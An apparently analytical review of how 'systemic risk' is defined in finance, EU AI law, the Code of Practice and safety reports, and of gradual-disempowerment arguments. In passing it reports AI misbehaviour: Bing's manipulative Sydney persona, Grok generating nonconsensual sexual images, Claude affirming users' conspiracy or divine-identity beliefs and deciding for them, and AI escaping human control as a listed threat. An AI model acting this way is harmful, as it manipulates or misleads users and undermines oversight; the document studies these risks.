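| Concentration and entry barriers | Many firms depend on a few providers that they cannot easily replace |
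| Model uniformity | Firms take similar positions and react to shocks in the same way |
| Overreliance and excessive trust | Success in good times encourages risk-taking, and users rush to get out when they find an error |
| Speed | Faster reactions deepen a crash and leave less time to stop it |
| Opacity and concealment | Firms can hide large exposures from supervisors and from one another |
| Malicious uses | Criminals or hostile states attack payment systems, or manipulate many investors at once |
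| Hallucinations and misinformation | Many people act on the same false information, then sell together when they learn the truth |
| Dependence on past data | Models misjudge rare disasters, so firms take too much risk |
| Untested legal status | A court ruling disables a provider that firms have no substitute for |
| Inscrutability | Surprising behavior or a newly found flaw starts a run on investments that relied on the model |

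Most of these features contribute to common exposure. If the four banks used the same credit model and it underestimated the danger of property loans, they could all end up with similar bad loans, even though each had followed the model carefully. A supervisor who looked only at what the banks had lent one another would see nothing wrong.

Cecchetti and colleagues add two features that AI might have in future: self-aware systems that escape human control, and complete human reliance on AI. Loss of control matters in their account because it could produce exposures that no human can see, or leave people without substitutes for systems they no longer control, whereas many AI safety researchers see it as a catastrophe in its own right. They list complete reliance, which resembles gradual disempowerment, because it would leave the financial system dependent on the preferences of AI providers.

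Cecchetti and colleagues describe possible mechanisms but do not estimate how strong the effects are. Monitoring challenges contribute to all five sources and untested legal status to only one, but a feature that contributes to only one source could still be the most dangerous. Some of the evidence so far suggests limited harm. Flash crashes, in which automated trading helps prices plunge within minutes, have usually reversed quickly and hurt few institutions. AI could also help banks and supervisors spot trouble earlier. Cecchetti and colleagues stress that the dangers come from how people choose to use AI, and most of their remedies adapt existing tools, such as capital requirements and "circuit breakers" that pause trading.

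### The complexity critique of AI rules

Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025) apply complexity research to AI regulation in general in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*. They point to the feedback that arises when developers train models on AI-generated data, and to the links between AI and critical infrastructure. They also propose principles for when regulators should step in under deep uncertainty.

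Many AI rules, including the EU AI Act, sort systems by how much harm officials expect from them and place heavier duties on the riskier categories. Paz (2025) makes a broader criticism in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, arguing that this approach assumes officials can list the harms in advance and companies will not change their behavior in ways that defeat the rules.

Paz imagines a regulator that requires bias audits for high-risk systems, such as those that make hiring or credit decisions. Companies respond by splitting each system into a filter, a recommendation model and a human review. Each component falls below the threshold for strict rules, and the audits find nothing wrong with any of them, so compliance looks excellent on paper. But together the components still discriminate. Small companies that cannot afford the paperwork also leave the market, which gives the large ones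 more power.

Paz says that this pattern occurs repeatedly but gives no data or cases. There is a partial example in finance. Kaufman and Scott describe how the first Basel Accord, an international agreement on bank capital, treated short-term loans between banks as fairly safe. In the early 1990s, East Asian banks borrowed heavily in dollars and lent the money out in local currencies. The rules did not account for the exchange-rate risk, and when the local currencies lost value, the debts helped cause a crisis.

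The example supports Paz's point that rules change behavior, but not the stronger conclusion that better risk categories cannot solve the problem. For instance, regulators could improve the category by auditing the whole hiring process instead of its components. Paz also proposes simulating rules before adopting them, tracking their results across the whole system and revising them regularly. Regulators could do all of this while still sorting systems by risk.

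### Stable and unfair

Paz's imaginary hiring market settles into a new arrangement that discriminates and is harder to challenge. Paz calls the result "emergent harm", meaning harm that arises from how the parts interact. It is not systemic risk in the stability sense, because the market does not collapse.

Suppose the four banks have plenty of capital, few loans to one another and a wide range of borrowers, but all refuse to lend to people from one poor district. They could go on like this for fifty years without a failure, and a regulator concerned only with stability would have no reason to object. Cecchetti and colleagues mention discrimination in a footnote but do not include it among the eleven features they list. That is a reasonable limit for a study of financial stability, but it means that when such a study finds banks to be safe, this is no evidence that they lend fairly.

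Some researchers want to widen the term. Hacker and colleagues count large-scale discrimination as a systemic risk, partly because it can do collective harm and destabilize institutions. If collective harm means only that many people are harmed at once, a bank regulator can accept the point without giving up the narrower definition. But the claim that discrimination destabilizes institutions is a prediction that could be false, and the fifty-year case suggests that it will not hold everywhere.

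Inequality may sometimes threaten financial stability. Renn and colleagues include growing inequality among the new global risks, and they cite evidence that it contributed to the 2008 crisis by increasing demand for credit and leading governments to support lending to avoid social tensions. A regulator who cared only about stability would then have a reason to worry about inequality, but only while it threatened the banks.

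## What does "systemic risk" mean in AI law and official AI reports?

Article 3(65) of the European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, ties "systemic risk" to what the most advanced AI models can do and to the harm they could cause. EU lawmakers took the phrase from finance, but under their definition nothing has to break down. EU officials who regulate AI may therefore be unable to ignore discrimination, whereas a bank regulator who cares only about stability can ignore it when it threatens no bank.

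### The definition in Article 3(65)

Hacker and colleagues find three conditions in the definition, and a risk must meet all of them.

- The risk is "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models.
- It has a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
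- It can spread "at scale across the value chain".

The value chain runs from the company that trains a model, through the companies that build products on it, to their customers. If a model tends to get the dose of a common drug wrong, a hospital's records software, a pharmacy's chatbot and an insurer's claims system that use the model could all repeat the error. This resembles common exposure in finance, which regulators worry about because it could bring down the banking system. But the AI Act's definition of systemic risk requires only a significant impact that can spread.

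The reference to the EU market is awkward because, as Hacker and colleagues point out, large-scale discrimination violates people's dignity whether or not it clearly affects trade. They think "Union market" can be read broadly, as a space that EU law creates and that fundamental rights help to define, but they would delete the phrase because the wording doesn't settle the matter. It may be there because the EU passed the Act under its power to harmonize rules for the internal market. But the Digital Services Act, an EU law on online platforms, rests on the same power and has no such condition.

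The first condition depends on Article 3(64), which defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed" the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. Carey calls this definition recursive, because whether a capability counts as high-impact depends on what other models can do at the time. Suppose a hospital adopts one of the best models available and keeps it for four years. Newer models may be far ahead by then, so the old model's capabilities may no longer count as high-impact, even though the hospital depends on it as much as before. Hacker and colleagues call this the "moving target problem".

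Some lawyers also worry that companies could exploit the wording by conceding that a risk is serious but denying that it is "systemic". The legal researcher Theodoros Karathanasis finds it confusing that the definition refers to both "high-impact" capabilities and a "significant impact" on the market, according to *Fitting “Systemic Risks” into a Taxonomy in the EU CoP*, the Chair AI Regulation's summary of his 2025 paper.

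### The computing threshold

Article 51 sets out which models count as having systemic risk, and therefore which companies have extra duties to assess and reduce that risk. A model qualifies if it has high-impact capabilities, or if the European Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Commission can consider, for example, how autonomous the model is and how many businesses use it.

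These things are hard to measure, so the Act also presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations (FLOP), which are basic arithmetic steps. A company can try to persuade the Commission that its model is an exception. Hacker and colleagues argue that high-impact capabilities alone should not be enough, because a very capable model with near-perfect safeguards might pose no systemic risk. They base this on the purpose and structure of the Act, and concede that the wording of Article 51 at first suggests otherwise.

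According to one of the Act's recitals, the thresholds should be "strong predictors" of a model's generality, capabilities and systemic risk. Carey doubts that computing power predicts risk that well. A model below the threshold could help run critical infrastructure, and one above it might do little harm. Developers can also improve a model by giving it more computing power when it answers questions, which does not add to the training total.

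The threshold will also cover more models over time. Carey puts the number of models above it in 2025 at around 25. The chairs who led the drafting of the *Safety & Security Chapter*, which covers systemic risk in the European Commission's Code of Practice, assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties. In a statement published with the Code, they cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass the threshold within a few years. They asked the Commission to update the threshold, which Article 51(3) allows without a new law, and to give companies a quick way to contest the presumption.

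The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The changes explained in its opening recitals do not alter the meaning of systemic risk. They concern the meaning of "safety component", the treatment of smaller companies, the duty to teach staff about AI, and a ban on AI systems that make fake intimate images of real people. The Commission's guidelines have had more effect on how to read the definition of systemic risk. Hacker and colleagues report that the guidelines assume high-impact capabilities are specific or unique to the most advanced models and do not include ordinary abilities such as generating text.

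### Three readings of "specific"

Older models can also write malware and produce biased text, so it is not obvious what would make a risk specific to advanced models. Hacker and colleagues consider three interpretations.

1. The *category* of risk must be specific to the most advanced models. This would exclude many risks, because older models can also assist with cyberattacks or disinformation to some degree.
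2. The *level* of risk must be significantly higher in the most advanced models. Level here means the probability of harm combined with its severity.
3. The risk must come from capabilities that the most advanced models have, even if other models have them too. This would include many problems with ordinary text generation.

Hacker and colleagues would prefer a more open definition but conclude that the second reading is current law. It fits the Act's general definition of risk and Recital 110, under which systemic risks increase with a model's capabilities.

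Suppose an old model raises a terrorist group's chance of completing a biological weapon by 0.01 percentage points, and a new one raises it by one percentage point. Under this reading, the risk is specific to advanced models because the new model adds a hundred times as much risk. Now suppose employers use both models to screen job applications, and both wrongly reject the same share of qualified women. That might harm millions of people, but it would not be a systemic risk under this reading of the Act, because the new model is no worse than the old one.

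This result makes more sense if the term is used to decide what extra checks the makers of the newest models should carry out. It would be strange if "systemic" meant "very serious".

### Early attempts to list the risks

Recital 110 gives varied examples of systemic risks, including major accidents, disruption of critical sectors, harm to democratic processes, cyberattacks, models that copy themselves, and harmful bias. It also lists an event that sets off a chain reaction affecting up to an entire city, field of activity or community. This is the only example close to the term's meaning in finance.

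In *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues (2024) tried to work out from academic literature what the term covers. They found 1,781 documents in three databases and kept 86 after removing duplicates and screening the rest. They used a rapid review of these to draw up 13 categories of systemic risk: control, democracy, discrimination, economy, environment, fundamental rights, governance, harms to non-humans, information, irreversible change, power, security and warfare. They also listed 50 sources of risk, such as development races and dependence on a few AI providers.

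They noted that they were departing from the financial sense of "systemic risk". They followed the AI Act instead because they expected its definitions to set precedents around the world. But they took the Act's definition to mean large-scale risks to society, leaving out its condition that a risk be specific to high-impact capabilities. Their search terms included "existential risk", "structural risk" and "societal impact", so a paper could be included in the review without using the phrase "systemic risk".

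This explains why the list includes AI systems that can suffer, along with pollution and nuclear war. Uuk and colleagues say they did not judge how plausible each risk was. Their taxonomy is a useful survey of the large-scale harms that academics discuss, but it is weaker evidence of what Article 3(65) covers.

*Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024), a survey from the same month, used a shorter list of four systemic risks from Recital 110: disruption of critical sectors; harm to democratic processes; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks; and harmful bias and discrimination. It asked 76 experts how well 27 safety measures would work against these risks. The experts rated reporting safety incidents and sharing security information highest, with between 70% and 91% agreeing that this would help, depending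 on the risk.

### The Code of Practice and its four specified risks

Eight months later, in July 2025, the Commission published the final Code of Practice, which also named four systemic risks. Only CBRN was on both lists, although the Code's harmful manipulation risk overlaps with harm to democracy on the earlier list.

The Code has two lists. Appendix 1.1 has five broad types of risk, one for each kind of harm that Article 3(65) names, including harm to fundamental rights. Examples in ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) range from major accidents to harm to democratic processes. Appendix 1.4 then names four specified systemic risks:

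- CBRN weapons and other CBRN threats
- loss of control
- cyber offence
- harmful manipulation

According to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, companies that sign the Code must always assess these four risks. They must also use the five broad types to identify any other systemic risks their models pose. To help them, the Code lists features that make a risk more likely to be systemic, such as causing harm that happens fast, builds on itself or is hard to reverse.

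Fundamental rights are therefore in the first list but not the second. Hacker and colleagues trace this to the negotiations. Some participants wanted to concentrate on extreme risks to society, while others wanted equal attention to harms such as discrimination, which may be more likely now but whose costs are harder for companies to predict. Hacker and colleagues think the resulting compromise leaves a serious gap, because companies may not look for discrimination if it is not on the compulsory list. Carey, who studied the Code in draft, saw fundamental rights moved to a section of risks for "potential consideration", and expects developers to favor risks they can measure with technical tests.

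The narrower list may reflect the chairs' view that the "core component" of the Act's definition is specificity to the most advanced capabilities. On that view, discrimination belongs on the list only if the newest models make it significantly worse. The evidence on this is mixed. In the studies that Hacker and colleagues cite, larger models with additional training sometimes show less explicit bias, but implicit bias seems to grow with size in some model families.

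Hacker and colleagues nevertheless conclude that large-scale discrimination qualifies, partly because people use advanced models more widely and trust them more. This argument is weaker than it looks because Article 3(65) deals with reach in the condition about market impact, not in the condition about capabilities. A biased model can harm more people because it is widely used, even if it is no more advanced than other models.

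However, Recital 110 connects systemic risk with a model's reach as well as its capabilities, and it includes harmful bias among its examples. So it would be hard to argue that discrimination can never be a systemic risk under the Act, and the Code's drafters did not claim this. They had a defensible reason to leave discrimination off the compulsory list, and the critics' objections apply more strongly to the Act's definition than to the Code.

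### A list instead of a definition

The Digital Services Act has no definition of systemic risk. Article 34 instead lists four categories that very large online platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, have to assess:

- the spread of illegal content
- negative effects on fundamental rights
- negative effects on civic discourse, elections and public security
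- negative effects related to gender-based violence, public health, children, and people's physical and mental well-being

A list shows a platform where to look, but not what the items have in common. Critics cited by Hacker and colleagues fear that this leaves the meaning open to political pressure and to bargaining with the platforms. Hacker and colleagues still prefer the list to the AI Act's definition. An old platform with 45 million users stays covered however advanced its competitors become, and nobody has to show an effect on the market.

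The AI Act and the Digital Services Act overlap when a platform builds in an AI model. Hacker and colleagues give the example of Grok, an AI model that produced large numbers of sexual images of people without their consent on the social network X. The platform could then spread those images to millions of users. Under Recital 118 of the AI Act, a very large platform that meets its duties under the Digital Services Act is presumed to have met the corresponding AI Act duties, unless significant new risks emerge. Hacker and colleagues think this can work only if the platform assesses the model and the recommendation algorithm together.

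### Four criteria and three test cases

Hacker and colleagues propose their own account of systemic risk, based on definitions from finance, complexity science and nuclear safety. It has four criteria: how large the harm is, whether it is collective and not just a sum of individual harms, whether it may be irreversible, and whether complex connections make it hard to predict or contain.

They also distinguish four levels at which such risks arise.

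1. **Single model:** many services depend on one model and share its errors.
2. **Multiple models:** different models fail together, for example because their developers used similar training data.
3. **Model and platform:** a platform's algorithms amplify what a model produces.
4. **Model and institution:** a police force, bank or government builds a model into its decisions.

A bank regulator would recognize the first two as forms of common exposure, but the last is less familiar. Hacker and colleagues give the example of predictive policing that entrenches past discrimination, which could continue for decades without the police force breaking down.

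They then test the two laws and their own criteria on three disputed cases. The table gives their conclusions on whether each is a systemic risk.

| Case | Digital Services Act | AI Act | Hacker and colleagues' criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large-scale discrimination | Yes, as an effect on fundamental rights | Yes, although the evidence on advanced models is mixed | Yes |
| Hallucination (AI output that is false or misleading) | Yes, if a very large platform or search engine uses the model | Doubtful | Generally yes, at scale |
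| Environmental harm | Arguably, through its effects on health and rights | Yes, because advanced models use disproportionate amounts of energy and water | Yes |

Better models hallucinate less. One study that Hacker and colleagues cite found a rate of 40% for GPT-3.5 and 29% for its successor, GPT-4. Under the second reading of "specific", that improvement counts against calling hallucination a systemic risk. Hacker and colleagues see one narrow argument that it could still qualify. Advanced models may make false claims more convincingly, so people may be more likely to act on them, and the overall harm could rise even as the error rate falls.

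All three cases meet Hacker and colleagues' criteria for systemic risk, but not every harm does. ChatGPT once falsely linked a Norwegian man to child murder. They regard that as a serious harm to him, but not a systemic risk if such cases remain rare.

### A stand-in for uncertainty

Carey has a different explanation for why the AI Act's definition is hard to apply. Lawmakers added the term "systemic risk" late, after the release of ChatGPT had disrupted their negotiations and before anyone knew what such models would do to society. Carey argues that the term is a proxy for this uncertainty, and that it lets lawmakers appear to act while leaving others to decide later what the risks are.

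Carey draws a parallel with EU fishing rules. Regulators once set the mesh size of nets so that small fish could escape, because scientists thought this would protect stocks. Experts later questioned catching the larger fish, since those were the most likely to produce large offspring. The rule had turned a scientific assumption into law, and then the science changed. Carey thinks lawmakers had even less settled science to work from with AI models.

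Carey sees two practical consequences. First, the companies that create systemic risk do much of the work of defining it, because they took part in the consultation on the Code and assess their own models. Second, a company that trains a model with systemic risk has many duties, but a company that builds a product on that model mostly has to be transparent about it, unless the product falls into one of the Act's high-risk categories. Yet the harm may depend on how the product uses the model.

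Carey does not conclude that governments should leave these models alone, and there is a good case for a crude threshold. People can apply a minimum driving age without arguing about each driver, and the rule does not imply that everyone below that age drives badly. Hacker and colleagues accept that a clear numerical limit can spare small companies extra duties and let officials concentrate on the most likely sources of risk. But they object that the AI Act puts the limit inside its definition of systemic risk, which implies that less advanced models cannot pose such risks. They would define systemic risk broadly and state separately which models have extra duties.

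That seems the better design, and it would also answer part of Carey's criticism. A company can estimate how much computing power its training will use, so the threshold gives it a fairly clear idea of whether the rules will apply. But to know which harms to look for, the company needs something like the Code's lists, because neither the threshold nor a broader definition would identify them.

### The meaning in the International AI Safety Report

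The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) divides risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. It uses "systemic risks" in the deployment sense, for risks that come from widespread use of highly capable AI. The categories serve to organize evidence, and the report has no legal force.

The Report's glossary goes further and defines systemic risks as arising from how AI changes human behavior, organizations or social structures, "rather than directly from AI capabilities". Under the AI Act, by contrast, a systemic risk has to be specific to capabilities. The two definitions could still overlap, because the glossary excludes only risks that arise directly from capabilities. If only the newest models could do most of an accountant's work, and firms across Europe used them to replace accountants, the job losses would come from widespread deployment, as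 in the Report's definition. They might also count under the Act, because older models could not have caused them.

Bengio and colleagues put only two topics under systemic risks.

- **Labour market impacts.** They cite studies from Denmark and the United States that found no effect of AI on overall employment. Other studies found falling employment among early-career workers in the occupations most exposed to AI.
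- **Risks to human autonomy.** This means people's ability to form their own beliefs and goals and act on them. Early evidence suggests that relying on AI tools can weaken critical thinking and lead people to trust AI output too readily.

The 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* had a longer list of systemic risks, and only the labour market is a heading in both editions. The 2025 list included effects on the labour market, the concentration of AI research in a few countries, market concentration and single points of failure, environmental damage and loss of privacy. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) gives copyright infringement as the sixth risk and criticizes the Report for not explaining how its experts chose the risks.

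Bengio and colleagues explain that they narrowed the 2026 edition to "emerging risks", which arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, and left bias, the environment, privacy and copyright to other bodies, such as a United Nations scientific panel. The definition of systemic risk did not change much between the two editions, so the shorter list does not mean that the experts stopped regarding environmental damage as systemic.

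It is more surprising that the 2026 edition moved single points of failure, because this is the topic closest to systemic risk in the stability sense. The 2025 edition listed it as a systemic risk, but the 2026 edition discusses it in the chapter on risk management, as one of the challenges that policymakers face.

The Code and the 2026 Report therefore classify the same risks very differently. The Code specifies four systemic risks and the Report has two, but no risk is on both lists. A company that signs the Code may still have to assess risks outside the Code's list if they meet the Act's definition.

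| Risk | Code of Practice (2025) | *International AI Safety Report 2026* |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN weapons | Specified systemic risk | Malicious use (biological and chemical weapons) |
| Cyberattacks | Specified systemic risk | Malicious use |
| Harmful manipulation | Specified systemic risk | Malicious use |
| Loss of control | Specified systemic risk | Malfunction |
| Hallucination | Not specified, but companies must consider it as a tendency of their models | Malfunction |
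| Large-scale discrimination | Not specified, but relevant to fundamental rights | Outside the Report's focus |
| Environmental harm | Not specified, but among the broader risks to consider | Outside the Report's focus; a systemic risk in the 2025 edition |
| Job losses | Not specified; possibly a risk to society as a whole | Systemic risk |
| Loss of human autonomy | Not specified; possibly a risk to fundamental rights or society as a whole | Systemic risk |
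| Failure of a model that many services share | Not specified; possibly a risk to safety or public security | A challenge for risk management; a systemic risk in the 2025 edition |

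## What does "gradual disempowerment" claim?

The International AI Safety Report raises the concern that individuals who rely on AI may stop thinking for themselves. Kulveit and colleagues, who are concerned with whole societies, argue that the economy, culture and the state have served people fairly well largely because they depended on people, and that AI could end that dependence. Their argument has five main steps.

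1. People steer these systems partly on purpose, for example by voting or by choosing what to buy. But the systems also run on human work and thought, so they have to keep people fed, educated and reasonably cooperative.
2. If AI replaces people in most roles, that second source of influence weakens. So does the first, because a strike has little force when the employer doesn't need the strikers.
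3. The systems already reward some things that are bad for people, such as addictive products. AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
4. When one system stops serving people, it can weaken the others too.
5. People could end up unable to command resources or influence what happens, and perhaps unable to meet their own basic needs.

Gradual disempowerment could happen even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked and companies and governments adopted AI for ordinary reasons such as lower costs. Training AI systems to follow instructions would therefore not be enough to prevent it.

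The second step matters most to the argument, and it is hard to test. Kulveit and colleagues point out that people have trouble seeing how much this dependence matters because no society has ever been without it.

### The economy, culture and the state

In the United States, about 60% of national income goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. Most people can buy coffee because they earn money by doing something useful, and farmers and baristas supply it because they want to earn money too. If AI did most of the work, wages would largely disappear, and companies would have less reason to make what people want.

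Earlier machines took over narrow tasks. A calculator does arithmetic, but somebody still has to know what to calculate. AI could do both. Companies that keep people in charge may lose to competitors that don't. AI is also cheap to copy, and employers pay no social security contributions for it. Automation could even speed up because people expect it. If they think AI will take over a profession, they have less reason to train for it, and employers then need AI more.

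In what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people lose influence but could stay wealthy if governments shared out the wealth AI produces. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until people can no longer afford some necessities.

The argument about culture is based on an idea from evolution. Beliefs and customs spread from person to person, and some harm the people who hold them. This harm has been limited because a belief that ruins every community that adopts it tends to disappear along with those communities. If AI systems could create ideas and pass them on to one another, a belief could spread without people holding it, and that limit would no longer apply. AI could also produce persuasive ideologies faster than people learn to resist them.

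Kulveit and colleagues offer an early example. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted a moody, manipulative personality called Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. Models from other companies could then adopt the same personality after a few lines of prompting. The harm was small, as Kulveit and colleagues say. The example is also weaker than it looks because Sydney spread largely through people who found it fascinating.

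States need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. This has given even harsh governments a reason to educate their citizens and avoid provoking them too far, since soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. AI could generate the tax revenue and replace much of the police force and army. Elections might continue, but politicians would depend on AI to draft and explain laws.

The best evidence for this part comes from "rentier states", which live on income such as oil revenue and tend to be less answerable to their citizens. The comparison is useful but limited. Norway remained a democracy after it found oil, but it still taxes its citizens' work. Good institutions that arose partly because the state depended on its citizens may survive if it depends on them less, but nobody knows whether they would survive if it didn't depend on them at all.

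### Why the systems might not correct each other

Influence between systems can protect people, as when the state regulates the economy or voters replace the government. Kulveit and colleagues argue that it can also work against people. Tobacco companies, for example, spent decades using their money to shape laws and public attitudes.

"Gradual Disempowerment" also argues that a remedy in one system can move the problem to another. Suppose a government taxes AI companies heavily and pays every citizen a generous income. Nobody is poor, but citizens now depend on the government for income, and it no longer needs their taxes. It can threaten protesters' payments without risking its own revenue. Similarly, a government that protects people from manipulative AI content gains more power over what they read.

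This is a good objection to relying on a single remedy, but it doesn't show that every combination would fail. Kulveit and colleagues say only that such measures *can* backfire. They think intervention is still possible, though they say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

### Which sense of "systemic"?

Kulveit and colleagues call gradual disempowerment a "systemic existential risk" in the subtitle of their paper. They think it would be an existential catastrophe if humanity permanently lost the ability to direct its own future, even if everyone lived comfortably. They also think the process could plausibly end in extinction, because people need a lot of resources to survive and might lose control of them.

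Of the three senses of "systemic risk", gradual disempowerment is closest to the deployment sense, because the danger comes from widespread use of AI across society. It doesn't fit the EU AI Act sense, because the argument doesn't depend on capabilities specific to the most advanced models at any one time; many modest improvements could add up to the same result.

The stability sense fits only in part. Problems spread from one system to another, as they do between banks, but the systems need not break down. In relative disempowerment, the economy grows quickly while people lose their say in it, and a financial regulator could still judge that economy to be very healthy.

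### A drift and a crash

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, describes a different slow route to catastrophe. She contrasts "decisive" risks, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligent machine, with "accumulative" ones, in which many smaller disruptions wear down society's resilience until some event causes an irreversible collapse.

Her main scenario is set in 2040. Deepfakes have made it hard to trust anything, hackers break into household devices, governments watch everyone, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Society survives all this, but then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity across three continents. Markets crash and riots break out. Countries that no longer trust one another cannot organize a joint response, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

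The cyberattack is only part of the explanation, because a healthier society might have recovered from it. This is systemic risk in the stability sense, and Kasirzadeh compares the monitoring she wants to how financial regulators watch for such risk.

It is less clear that the collapse would be permanent. Kasirzadeh acknowledges that past civilizations have collapsed without ending humanity, but replies that the modern world is much more closely connected, and gives COVID-19 as an example of a local crisis that quickly became global. The pandemic is good evidence that trouble can spread fast, but not that a collapse would be irreversible, because the world largely recovered from the disruption.

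Kulveit and colleagues cite Kasirzadeh's account as related work, but she fears that society will collapse, and their account does not require a collapse. They even treat the possibility of collapse as a safeguard. In the past, systems that failed to meet basic human needs eventually fell apart because they relied on people. A state that ran on AI might carry on despite failing its people, which is one of the outcomes Kulveit and colleagues fear.

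The two problems need different remedies. Backup power stations and better cybersecurity would help in Kasirzadeh's scenario, but they would do nothing to restore people's influence over an automated economy, and might make that economy harder to disrupt. A law that reserved important decisions for people could preserve their influence, but it wouldn't keep the electricity running after a cyberattack. A society could still face both problems. Mass unemployment, for example, could reduce workers' bargaining power and leave a country less able to cope with a shock.

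### One label for both

Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, groups the two accounts under "gradual loss of control". The paper traces six kinds of catastrophic risk from source to harm. The grouping makes some sense because both accounts involve many actors and an outcome that no one has to intend, as do Google DeepMind's structural risks.

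The definition and the step-by-step pathway in Chin's entry don't match. The definition comes from Kasirzadeh and includes a critical event that triggers a catastrophe. The pathway comes from Kulveit and colleagues and has no such event. In it, capable AI spreads, displaces workers and leaves people unable to afford basic necessities.

Chin's historical parallel is the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when automated trading helped to briefly wipe almost $1 trillion off American share values. Traders had automated the market over years, so the crash shows how a slow change can lead to a sudden failure, but it provides little evidence about slow changes that never lead to one. Chin notes that nobody lost their autonomy in the crash.

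A regulator relying on the definition would look for falling resilience and possible triggers. The regulator might find neither in a stable economy run by AI where people had no influence, even though the harm at the end of Chin's own pathway had already happened.

### Would people resist?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that neither account gives enough weight to resistance. He accuses both of technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and dictates how society changes. He also says that they include only feedback that makes matters worse and show society sliding toward disaster without meaningful opposition.

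Jedlička can point to many cases of workers resisting new technology. English textile workers, the Luddites, smashed machines in 1811–1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. More recently, unions in creative industries have gone on strike for rules on AI. Jedlička also expects countries to adopt AI at different speeds, and thinks the European Union's social protections might soften the shock of job losses.

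Jedlička's own proposal is the "social singularity". A technological singularity is a hypothetical threshold at which AI transforms the world. Jedlička argues that the mere expectation of it could cause an upheaval first, large enough to redirect or stop AI development, because people can organize before they lose their jobs.

Some of this criticism is too strong. Kulveit and colleagues discuss how people could push back through strikes, boycotts, regulation, protest and revolution, but they claim that AI would weaken these forms of resistance. Unions lose leverage when employers have an alternative to human workers, and a government with AI surveillance might detect an uprising before it starts. Jedlička mentions the point about surveillance but thinks Kulveit and colleagues treat conflict only in passing.

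"Gradual Disempowerment" argues that people adopt AI because companies and states compete, and anyone who refuses may lose out to someone who doesn't. This is close to what Zwetsloot and Dafoe meant by structure. The argument can still be too deterministic, but "technological determinism" isn't quite the right name for it, because the pressure comes from other people as well as from the technology.

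Kulveit and colleagues propose compulsory human oversight of critical decisions, limits on what AI systems may own, and higher taxes on income that AI generates. They expect such rules to serve mostly as "stopgaps", because the more a rule cuts profits, the more reason companies have to get around it. They also respond to the point about different countries, arguing that if the cautious ones grow more slowly, the most powerful economies could end up being those where people have the least influence. Variation between countries therefore helps only if the cautious ones can keep up or persuade the others to join them.

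Jedlička's argument about timing is stronger. Surveillance good enough to prevent every uprising doesn't exist at the start, when employers and governments still need people, so workers could use their leverage while they have it. Kulveit and colleagues give one reason they might not, though they don't present it that way. In their simplified model, wages rise early in automation and collapse later, so workers would be doing well when a strike would be most effective. But if Jedlička is right that people act on what they expect, warnings about the later collapse could persuade them to organize early. Kulveit and colleagues presumably hope their own warning will have a similar effect.

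His criticism of Kasirzadeh has a similar problem. Her scenario does include protests and riots, as well as citizens whose resistance to surveillance leads governments to watch them more closely. Her diagram of the slow path also has a zigzag line to allow for temporary recoveries. But she doesn't explain why the recoveries wouldn't last.

Jedlička has shown that the outcome depends on how strong resistance is compared with the pressure to adopt AI. Neither side has measured that, so he has not shown that gradual disempowerment is unlikely. He also concedes that the Luddites' direct impact was often short-lived, that failed revolts can strengthen those in power, and that events might follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before an upheaval.

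### Disempowerment in conversations with Claude

In January 2026, researchers at Anthropic and their co-authors published *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), which reports figures on "disempowerment" from 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's AI assistant, Claude, during one week in December 2025. Two of the four authors had also worked on the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, but "disempowerment" has a different meaning here.

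Sharma and colleagues call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgments don't reflect their real values, or their actions go against those values. It is rarely possible to tell from a transcript what someone values, so the study mostly measures the *potential* for disempowerment. One AI model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and another rated the rest from "none" to "severe". In a check, more than 95% of the second model's ratings were within one level of human ratings.

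Severe potential was rare.

- **Beliefs:** about 1 conversation in 1,300. In typical cases, Claude told users that they were right about a plot against them or about their divine identity.
- **Actions:** about 1 in 6,000, according to BOOM's *Anthropic Paper Flags 'Disempowerment' Risks in Real-World AI Chats*, a news report on the study. Some users let Claude make one decision after another for them.
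- **Value judgments:** somewhere between those two rates. Some users asked Claude to decide whether they or their partners were in the wrong, and accepted the verdict.

If a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day, the first rate would mean about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software development.

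Some conversations also showed signs of actual harm. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted false beliefs, and sometimes acted on them. In 0.018%, users seemed to have acted against their own values. Some regretted sending messages that Claude had written for them, and made comments such as "it wasn't me". The true rates are probably higher, because people don't always tell the chatbot when they regret something.

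A separate sample of more than 500,000 user-rated interactions suggests that potential disempowerment became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues can't say why. Possible causes include changes in Claude, in who uses it, in who leaves ratings, and in how much users reveal about themselves. Users rated interactions with potential disempowerment more favorably than average, which is a problem if companies train their models on such ratings.

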